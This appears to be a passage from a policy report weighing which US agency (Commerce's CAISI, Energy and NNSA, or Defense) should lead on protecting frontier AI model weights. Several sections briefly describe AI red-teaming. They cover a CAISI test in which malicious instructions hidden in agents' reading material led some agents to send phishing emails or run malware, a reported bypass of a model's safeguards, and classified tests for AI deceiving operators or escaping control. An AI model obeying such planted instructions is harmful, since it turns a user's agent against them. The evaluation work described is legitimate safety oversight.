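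Meanwhile, the White House was planning in October to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's leaders had now been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will lead CAISI to soften or suppress findings the technology industry dislikes. Others think it could bring the center more prominence and money.

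The department can easily rename and reorganize CAISI partly because no statute defines the center. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put it into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Until a bill like this passes, a developer that agreed to work with CAISI as its lead agency could not be sure who would run the center a year later or where it would be located.

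### The testing agreements

CAISI's strongest qualification is its access to models. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, later renegotiated them, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). No SRMA has a comparable record with these companies.

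The center's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, a role already close to an SRMA's duty of sector coordination. The center is also supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as AI help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

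One of CAISI's best-known publications is its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Republican senator cited it in a letter supporting the center's research (Budd, 2026). In one test, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulated environment.

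This work took skilled people who understood both AI agents and how attackers trick them. But DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to download, so the evaluation had nothing to do with keeping weights secret. The result also suited an administration that wants the world to use American AI, so it does not show whether CAISI would publish an unwelcome finding about an American company.

Since mid-2026, outsiders have had less to judge by. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, June 2026). The halt was not total, because the center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. In November, the center also issued draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do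 without it, and asked for comments by February 22 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

An agency advising developers on the security of their model weights would have to keep most of that advice secret, so CAISI's silence is not a strong reason against choosing it. But Congress and the public would then have to take the center's competence largely on trust.

### From testing models to protecting them

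An evaluator can test what a model will do when somebody misuses it by sending it thousands of prompts through an ordinary connection, without learning which building holds the weights or how many employees can copy them. Someone protecting the weights has to know both, and also whether a foreign intelligence service has approached a contractor and whether the chips and network equipment are trustworthy.

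Testing AI models and helping developers protect themselves require some of the same knowledge. To test whether a model can break into a network, CAISI needs staff who know how break-ins work. Those staff also learn early what AI-assisted attackers will soon be able to do, which would help a developer plan its defenses. CAISI must protect its own access to the unreleased models it tests, so it should have some practical experience of guarding other organizations' secrets. Because its staff already talk to the developers' technical teams, a developer that wanted help would know whom to call, if those staff had not left.

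CAISI's published duties do not include vetting personnel, physical security or catching spies. Its instructions are to lead unclassified evaluations. Some of its agreements allow testing in classified settings, but it relies on partners such as the Energy Department for that work. Commerce also has no coordinating councils for AI and no established way to pass threat warnings to AI developers, while CISA and Energy have used such channels in other sectors for years.

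NIST could fill part of the gap, since companies and agencies across the economy, including AI developers, already use its security standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a patchwork of standards in their security frameworks, including NIST's general catalog of security controls, guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) and an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights.

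No widely accepted standard existed for securing frontier AI itself, though NIST and others were reportedly working on one. Writing that standard is the task Commerce is best suited for. Developers could build to it, and inspectors from any agency could check against it. But it would have no effect on companies that did not use it. There are few enough frontier developers that NIST could ask each one whether it used the standard, but NIST could not make any of them comply.

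### The export-control order of June 2026

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to determine users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

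The letter followed reports that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter.

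Commerce relied on an "is-informed" letter. Normally BIS writes a rule listing the goods and technologies that need an export license, and the public can comment on it. In an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that a particular export needs a license, and the requirement applies at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

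The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds relied on a strained reading of the law. BIS had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet was not an export if the user never received the underlying technology or code. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

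Commerce backed down before any court had ruled on the order. On June 26 it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on July 1. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organizations, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

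### What the order means for Commerce's authority

The Commerce Department used existing law to take two leading products off the market in one evening with a single letter. No other candidate for lead agency has used civilian law to take such forceful action against a frontier developer.

However, this power is a poor fit for protecting weights from theft, because export licenses govern only the transfers a developer chooses to make. Export controls could still help indirectly. Rozenshtein considers weights the part of an AI system that fits export law best, because they are the technology itself. If BIS required a license before foreign employees could handle them, fewer people would be in a position to steal them. But the same rule could shut out some of the researchers a developer most needs, including those who fix its security problems.

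Commerce could also bargain with companies for promises about guarding model weights, just as it lifted the June controls in exchange for promises. But a private bargain would bind only the company that made it, and the next company would have no way of knowing what Commerce expected.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter. He said the law did not require such a review, since that process applies to license applications. He also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary process in the president's June executive order, under which developers can show models to the government before releasing them. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, an increase equal to almost 18 times CAISI's annual spending.

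### What it means for trust

A company deciding whether to show CAISI a new model would want to know whether the results could get the model banned. The evidence from June is contradictory. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, Kessler said that was CAISI's job. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI appeared to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its findings seemed to have had little influence, while presidential advisers and business leaders had apparently mattered more.

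Neither account supports making Commerce the lead agency. If Kessler is right, a company was shut down on the basis of a voluntary test it had agreed to. If Transformer is right, the department has the government's best civilian evaluators of AI but did not listen to them at a critical time.

The Atlantic Council concluded that companies may stop sharing information if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. It proposed that CAISI do the evaluations and that BIS restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, under published criteria that do not depend on what companies volunteer. This would make the process more predictable, but developers might be even more careful around CAISI's staff if the staff's findings could lead to restrictions on their products.

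So far the companies have kept cooperating. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. But a break-in is much easier to hide than a product a company wants to sell. A developer that found signs of a foreign spy in its network would have to consider that, if it told Commerce, the department might decide its models were too risky to export. This is a greater problem for Commerce than for CISA, which has no power to restrict exports.

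### RAND's model of a Commerce regulator

Mitch and colleagues worked out what a Commerce Department with proper authority over AI security might look like. They compared American systems for making companies meet security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and payment cards. They say they compared seven systems, but they list eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

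They concluded that such systems need leadership and institutional capacity, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance, and a way of enforcing it. By capacity they mean legal powers, technical expertise and enough staff to check compliance. Several of their cases show what happens when capacity is lacking. The electricity industry's reliability body could not make every utility follow its standards until 2005, when Congress gave it the power to impose penalties. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. The federal program that approves cloud services became so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones.

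Their most demanding proposal would turn CAISI into an AI Safety and Security Institute, still inside Commerce. Congress would give it the power to set and enforce security rules. A five-member board confirmed by the Senate would oversee its main decisions. The institute would sort developers by how much computation they use in training. Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train would face the strictest rules, including having to stop sophisticated state attackers from reaching or copying their weights.

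A developer in that group would write a security plan for the institute to approve. It would report serious incidents within 72 hours and smaller ones every quarter, and allow inspections. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue. The institute could also halt the training of a new model until the developer fixed a critical problem.

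The study scored this plan against three looser alternatives:

| Approach | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the Commerce institute | High | High | Low |
| Security approval as a condition of selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
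| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The last row is closest to what an SRMA offers. Making CAISI an SRMA without new powers would therefore mean adopting the approach that RAND rated lowest for security, though an attentive agency might do better than that rating.

The scores are the researchers' judgments. They found too little public data to say which of the existing systems had made companies most secure, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. They were also comparing types of regulation, so a high score for the Commerce institute does not show that Commerce would do the job better than CISA. They named CISA and the General Services Administration, which runs the cloud approval program, as other agencies that could lead with more staff and money.

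Under the plan, teams from the NSA or CISA could carry out the simulated attacks on developers, as they already do for defense contractors. The institute would receive the results, so its staff would need to understand an attack well enough to judge the developer's response, but not to carry one out. The plan aims for levels 3 and 4 on RAND's five-level scale of security for model weights. RAND reserves level 5 for models that handle secret and top secret data, so even a well-funded Commerce regulator would aim for less protection than RAND thinks the most sensitive models need.

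The study's emphasis on capacity also counts against giving CAISI the lead role in its current form. The plan assumes a new staff of experts in AI security, cybersecurity, regulation and risk analysis, most of whom CAISI would have to recruit.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

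OpenAI recognizes that today's CAISI could not do this. It wants Congress to make the center permanent and fund it properly, with a director who reports to the Secretary of Commerce or another cabinet-level official. It also asks for faster hiring, competitive pay, access to classified computers and help from the national security agencies. OpenAI would add duties only as CAISI became able to handle them.

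The blueprint covers the security of weights only briefly. Companies would have to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review the security of frontier models, among other things. Supervising assessors might suit a standards body, but it would leave CAISI with little first-hand knowledge of how well any developer was protected.

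A developer understandably prefers an evaluator that cannot stop it from releasing a model. Anthropic, however, published its own framework eight days later and proposed that government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail testing. Developers have other reasons to like CAISI, such as its technical staff and the testing they have already done together. Still, OpenAI's support would be stronger evidence of trust if CAISI could block releases.

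Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization. Khan's main doubt is whether CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. Permission is automatic if CAISI misses a deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times the present level. Khan thinks the cost of computing would matter less than the cost of setting up classified systems and hiring experts whom the companies also want.

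The experts CAISI needs have mostly worked at frontier developers and may hope to return, so Khan wants cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules. April's events also suggest the opposite risk, that candidates will be rejected because of where they worked. Khanna wrote that many people believed Commerce had dropped Burns because of the administration's hostility toward his former employer. Rejecting candidates for that reason would shrink an already small pool.

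Khan also questions the private assessors. They make sense for cloud services, where there are too many companies for the government to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than a new private industry could, and developers would not be paying their own assessors. The argument is even stronger for model weight security, because a spy could steal the details of a developer's defenses from any outside firm that studies them.

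The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a similar expansion, with high-security computing and specialist staff for a "CAISI+" inside Commerce. All of these plans would require the government to build a new agency around CAISI. That may still be quicker than starting from nothing, since CAISI already has the agreements and some of the people.

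### Promoting an industry and policing it

Commerce exists largely to help American business grow. The usual objection to putting such a department in charge of an industry's security is that it will be lenient with companies when security would reduce their sales. The standard example is the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. CAISI's duties contain the same tension, because it is to improve the security of AI systems while guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

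The Commerce Department's role in promoting industry is less of a problem for an SRMA than it would be for a regulator, because an SRMA advises companies and cannot punish them. Other SRMAs promote their industries too. The Agriculture Department, for example, promotes farm exports and shares responsibility for the security of the food sector. Sympathy for an industry can even help an SRMA, because companies are more likely to talk to a sympathetic adviser.

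Unlike pollution or unsafe products, which mostly harm other people, theft of weights also harms the developer. A developer whose weights end up in China has lost an asset that was very expensive to make, and Commerce, as the promoter of American AI, has a strong reason to prevent that. But promotion and protection conflict when security measures slow research or delay a product. A department that measures its success by American market share may then accept a developer's assurance that its existing defenses are good enough.

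In June, Commerce acted against one of the country's leading AI companies within days of a complaint, which makes it hard to argue that the department is simply too soft. But it acted by private letter, without public criteria, against a company already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The Atlantic Council's division of labor and RAND's Senate-confirmed board would both make such decisions harder to bias for or against a company. Congress would have to write either proposal into law for it to outlast the current Secretary, and the House bill on CAISI would be a natural place to start.

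## The Energy Department as lead agency for AI developers

The Energy Department is the only civilian candidate that both serves as an SRMA and guards secrets that foreign states have tried to steal for decades. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department also has 17 national laboratories, with some of the government's best computers and AI researchers. However, these strengths are in separate parts of a very large department, and none of those parts is responsible for protecting AI developers.

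### What CESER does

CESER, the office that does the SRMA work, watches for threats to electricity, oil and gas companies, runs exercises with them and helps restore energy supplies after disasters. It had $190 million for fiscal year 2026, $10 million less than the year before, according to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. For 2027 the department has requested about $160 million, a cut of 16 percent.

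That money pays for only 67 federal employees, nine of them at a laboratory. About two-thirds of CESER's 2026 budget, or $129 million, goes to the national laboratories, whose specialists do much of the technical work. In one program, they look for security flaws in the control equipment that utilities buy, and CESER then works with the manufacturers to fix the flaws. The servers and network equipment in an AI data center could go through similar tests.

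Two other CESER programs come closer to what a frontier AI developer needs. One puts sensors on energy companies' networks to detect intruders. The other, the Energy Threat Analysis Center, combines what companies see on their networks with government intelligence. Similar services might help a developer detect a foreign spy who is trying to stay hidden, which is probably the hardest part of protecting model weights. But the developer would have to let a government program monitor a network that also carries its customers' data. The center is also still developing, and CESER's plans for 2027 include giving it secure connections for handling government data. In June 2026 the House passed a bill on the center, along with three others on energy security (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Energy and Commerce Legislation to Strengthen Grid and Cyber Security* (2026)).

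CESER also administers emergency powers that let the department give orders to power companies, but not to AI developers. The Atomic Energy Act gives the department control over nuclear weapons design information even when a private company produces it. That control might cover some of what a model can output, but it would be a strange basis for rules on protecting model weights. The department therefore has roughly the same authority over AI developers as CISA, and would need a new law to set security requirements for them.

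### A risk assessment from 1980

In August 2019 GAO reported that the Energy Department had not fully analyzed cyber risks to the electric grid. The department's assessment relied on a model of only part of the grid as it was around 1980. GAO recommended a plan for grid cybersecurity that included a full assessment of the risks. The department agreed, but in March 2026 it still could not say when it would issue the plan.

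A follow-up, GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021), found that the department's plans also neglected the local distribution systems that carry power to customers. Officials said they had prioritized power plants and long-distance lines, a defensible choice. The recommendation to cover distribution more fully was still open in January 2025.

The 2019 audit also made two recommendations to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, and FERC has carried out both. In March 2026 it approved a binding standard meant to protect against coordinated attacks on many smaller sites. FERC was slow too, but it had to work through public comments and an industry standards body. The Energy Department needed nobody's permission to finish its own plan, so a lack of authority does not explain its delay.

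CESER now plans to complete a national register that grades threats to the energy sector, which could supply much of the missing assessment. An AI sector would be far easier to assess because it would consist of about five companies rather than a continental grid. But frontier developers change their systems within months, so their lead agency would have to update its assessments much faster than the Energy Department has done for electricity.

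### Why the energy sector is a model for others

Brooks and colleagues are among the clearest sources for the view that the Energy Department is one of the best SRMAs. They based that judgment on interviews with unnamed experts from industry and government, which are better evidence of the department's reputation than of its effect.

The industry itself was responsible for much of what Brooks and colleagues admired. The electricity council consists of chief executives because the industry chose to send them, and chief executives can commit money and staff quickly. The council's charter describes it as voluntary and self-governed (Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, 2023). The council also set up a program through which companies help each other restore computer systems after a cyberattack. The council says that more than 190 organizations take part and that together they serve over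 85 percent of the country's electricity and natural gas customers.

The heads of the frontier AI companies could form a similar council fairly easily, since there are few of them. Mutual aid would be harder. Most utilities serve separate territories, so they can send engineers to help a neighbor without helping a competitor. An AI developer would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers into its network, particularly near the model weights.

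The Colonial Pipeline attack provides some evidence of how the department performs in a crisis. The White House put Energy, not TSA, in charge of coordinating the federal response, and Brooks and colleagues report that, by most accounts, it did the job admirably. However, the main concern was fuel supply, which the department understands well, and responding to a theft of model weights would require different skills.

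Even in this sector, companies do not tell the government everything. The electricity industry's information-sharing center belongs to the body that writes and enforces the industry's reliability standards, under FERC's oversight. The center says it is separate from enforcement, but company lawyers sometimes advise against sharing information with it because of the legal risk. Brooks and colleagues saw no obvious solution, since the center would probably lose money and useful relationships if it were moved. An agency starting afresh with AI developers could avoid the problem by keeping the people who receive reports of break-ins well away from those who impose penalties.

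The Department of Energy (2023) told a House subcommittee that SRMAs need to specialize by sector. This is a good reason to leave electricity with CESER, but also a reason not to give it the AI developers. CESER knows substations and gas pipelines and would have to learn a new industry, so the department would probably do better to set up a separate office for AI developers.

### The laboratories and the Genesis Mission

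The national laboratories are the main reason to consider the Energy Department. They employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill from Senator Manchin's office. Senator Luján's office (2023) claimed that the department had the strongest AI expertise in the government and was the only agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI. Luján was promoting a bill to give the department more AI work, and his state, New Mexico, has two of the largest laboratories. Even so, no other civilian candidate has comparable computers or nearly as many scientists.

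The Energy Department plans to add one supercomputer built with the chipmaker AMD and two built with Oracle and Nvidia (Department of Energy 2026). Its 2027 budget request would support seven new ones. The department's laboratories do not need as much computing power as the developers' data centers, because testing a model takes far less computing than training it.

Much of this capacity now serves the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The mission connects the laboratories' computers, scientific data and AI models, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one scientific or technological challenge, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven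 Genesis Mission*. FedScoop (2026) reported that the department showed a video demonstration on July 22, 2026, about a month before the deadline but after several delays and false starts. Around 278 teams were to get access. A related platform, the American Science Cloud, has since opened to 342 organizations (GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research*).

The Genesis Mission gives laboratory staff practice in running large AI models and agents, so they should understand a developer's systems better than most officials would. But it also trains them to make models and data easy for hundreds of organizations to use, whereas keeping model weights secure depends on letting very few people reach them. The mission's managers will also judge staff by their scientific results, which staff would not produce while helping a company find a spy.

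### NNSA's classified tests

NNSA leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. Its testers try to get a model to reveal information that would help someone build a weapon. This work requires people with clearances, because an uncleared tester may not recognize a dangerous answer and cannot be told why it is dangerous. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, called the agency "uniquely situated" to do it (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)).

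The best-documented case is Anthropic's work with NNSA, which began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year trying to misuse the company's Claude models in a secure environment (Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*). Anthropic and NNSA then worked with the national laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic began using it on real conversations (Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*). The company offered the arrangement as an example for other developers to follow.

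The partnership is good evidence of trust, because a leading developer let a nuclear weapons agency attack its products for a year and then chose to build something with the agency. It also went further than an ordinary evaluation because it gave the developer a working safeguard. But it concerned what users could get out of Claude, and NNSA's special expertise was in nuclear weapons. Like CAISI's tests, it did not require the government to learn how the company protects its weights.

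Politics may also have disrupted the relationship. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Secretary designated the company a supply chain risk. Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order could affect the joint work. An order to stop using a company's products need not stop the government from testing them, but it is less clear whether such an order covers a jointly built tool. Any lead agency would need a clear exemption from such orders for its security work, because a developer's model weights still need protection from theft during a dispute with the White House.

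### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the Energy Department the government's tester of advanced AI. The White House was warning at the time that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in RAND's plan for a Commerce regulator. Their developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary needed for the program, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release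 its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The program would run classified tests, with attackers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", to estimate how likely an AI system was to cause harms, including deceiving its operators, escaping human control, threatening infrastructure and seriously eroding labor markets. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligent AI, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

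Despite its penalties, the bill would let a developer release a model that did badly in the tests, as long as the developer had taken part and supplied the requested material. It provides no money and does not say which part of the department would run the program. The choice between NNSA, CESER and the science laboratories would largely determine what kind of agency the developers got.

The bill might make model weights less secure. It sets no standard for how developers must protect them. Its closest provision lists, among the harms to be tested for, the risk that a foreign adversary turns a system into a weapon. Yet the bill would let the department collect weights from every frontier developer without saying how to store them. One government facility could then hold copies of all the most capable American models, which would make it a better target than any single company. The Secretary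 could reduce this danger by having staff test the models on the developers' own machines, which the bill does not prohibit.

As of June 2026, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it was referred on the day it was introduced (LegisLetter's *S. 2938*). It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Manchin's earlier bill, which would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for AI, including work on evaluating AI's risks, also expired at the end of a Congress (AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*).

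### Turning laboratory talent into an office

The Energy Department's laboratories have many AI researchers, but research expertise alone does not equip the department to serve an industry. An SRMA has to take calls at night, send companies warnings they can use, and know which executive can act on them. Laboratory scientists mostly work on projects with their own budgets and deadlines. Contractors run all but one of the laboratories, so an official in Washington cannot simply reassign their staff when a developer calls.

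The best reply to this objection is that CESER already connects the laboratories to an industry. Its small federal staff decides what energy companies need and pays the laboratories to provide it. The department could copy this arrangement for AI at a modest cost. CESER spends about $246,000 per employee on pay and benefits, so an office of 20 people would cost around $5 million a year before any laboratory work, compared with the nearly $54 billion the department requested for 2027.

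Hiring the 20 people would be harder than funding their posts, because AI companies would pay many of them several times as much. The department also lost 3,050 federal employees in 2025, though it now plans to rehire some staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*. It could borrow specialists from the laboratories at first, but companies' trust depends on working relationships, which the office would lose whenever borrowed staff returned to their laboratories.

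### The laboratories' own security failures

Security failures at the department's own laboratories weaken its claim to know how to guard secrets. In 1999 investigators discovered that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had copied nuclear weapons codes from a secure computer system to an unsecured one and onto portable tapes. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and the government never showed that he had passed the codes to anyone. The same year, a presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman titled its report on the department *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. Congress created NNSA partly in response.

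The Lee case closely resembles the theft of model weights. In both, an insider with a legitimate reason to use valuable files copies them to an unauthorized location. Lee's copying took place at a laboratory with armed guards, background checks and separate classified computers, protections that few technology companies had at the time.

The more recent break-ins are less informative about this department in particular. In 2020 Russian hackers used tampered software from SolarWinds to enter the networks of several departments, including Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security. In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach some NNSA systems, though the department said very few were affected. Neither incident is known to have exposed weapons secrets, which NNSA keeps on separate networks.

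A defender of the department could fairly argue that it has learned from these failures and that no other civilian candidate has had to protect anything so valuable for so long. The department has its own counterintelligence staff, grants its own security clearances and belongs to the intelligence community, so it could probably brief a developer's cleared employees without waiting for another agency. CISA and Commerce would depend more on other agencies to do this.

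It is less clear how much of that experience a developer could use. The laboratories protect weapons designs by keeping them off the internet and limiting access to people with clearances and a need to know. A developer has to run its models on thousands of machines that answer requests from the public, and many of its best researchers are foreign nationals who could not get a clearance. The laboratories' methods would suit unreleased models better, since a company can keep those on isolated machines for a while. For models already on sale, the department would have to develop new methods with the companies.

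### A partner and customer of the companies

The department needs the AI industry. In December 2025 it signed agreements on the Genesis Mission with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department says partners have since committed more than $800 million to the mission. It also plans to have private developers build AI data centers on its land. A 2025 law gave the department $150 million to work with industry on AI models for science. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reported that the department's three nuclear weapons laboratories were already bringing AI into their work.

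An official who finds a serious weakness at one of these companies might therefore hesitate to press for a fix. Doing so could delay a model that the laboratories are waiting for or embarrass a partner whose contribution the department has just announced. Commerce, which promotes American AI, has a similar conflict, but Energy's is more direct because its own projects depend on particular companies.

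Being a customer also has an advantage, because the department already has the authority to write security requirements into its contracts. A developer that wanted to work with the weapons laboratories would have a strong reason to accept them. But those requirements might protect only the copies of a model that the department uses. To protect the original weights, the department would also have to insist on standards for the developer's own network, and a developer with many private customers could refuse.

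The conflict would become more serious if Congress also made the department an enforcer, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose. The same Secretary would then be a developer's partner, its confidential adviser on break-ins and the official who could fine it $1 million a day. Congress could reduce the problem by putting the evaluation program in NNSA and the advisory office elsewhere. NNSA has its own administrator and some legal independence from the rest of the department. The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission is a precedent. A separate regulator took over reactor licensing, while the weapons work and research eventually went to the Energy Department.

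## The Defense Department and the National Security Agency as lead

The Energy Department has long experience guarding secrets, but other agencies collect much of the intelligence on who is trying to steal them. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects a large share of it by intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign computer networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The department is the SRMA for the defense industrial base, and its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people for security clearances and inspects companies that hold classified material.

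These Defense Department components all answer to the Secretary of Defense, but their work differs so much that choosing the NSA as lead agency for AI developers would be very different from choosing DCSA.

### A sector held together by contracts

The Defense Department is its sector's customer, which gives it a source of power that most SRMAs lack. About 200,000 companies supply it, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and roughly three-quarters of them are small businesses. Since 2016 the department has written security requirements into its contracts. A company that holds "controlled unclassified information" (government information that is sensitive but not classified) must meet 110 of them.

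For years the department mostly took companies' word that they complied. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not comply consistently. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Ten is a small sample, but if most contractors had been complying, at least one of the ten should have passed.

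The Defense Department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC) in 2020, after Congress ordered it to write a common framework. The program has three levels.

| Level | What the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm if the information is defense-related, otherwise the company, every three years |
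| 3 | Controlled information that needs more protection | The same 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

The Defense Department took more than five years to get the program into contracts. Companies complained that the first version was complicated and expensive, so the department announced a simpler one in November 2021 and finished the rule for it in October 2024. The requirements began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025. Companies could assess themselves at first, and the department planned to start requiring outside assessments widely a year later.

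Auditors doubted that the department was ready. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) found that the department had not properly run the process for approving assessment firms. MeriTalk reported that the auditors examined 11 of 48 firms. In March 2026, GAO found that the department's plans fully covered six of the seven elements of a good strategy. The plans were weakest on outside factors that could derail the program, such as a shortage of assessors.

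By late 2025 there were 92 approved firms and 633 certified assessors. If even a tenth of the department's suppliers needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete more than 70 a year. Officials told GAO that the department's leaders could grant waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of checking.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the move to outside assessments, mainly because of the cost to small businesses. Its chief information officer kept the self-assessments in force. The department had estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, and the Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. CSIS pointed out that some of that money would go toward fixing weaknesses that the companies should already have fixed.

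The department asked industry for comments and got more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favor of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That support was to be expected, since the companies that replied would have had to pay. In the meantime, the department is relying on self-assessments and some evaluations by its own staff. In October its task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

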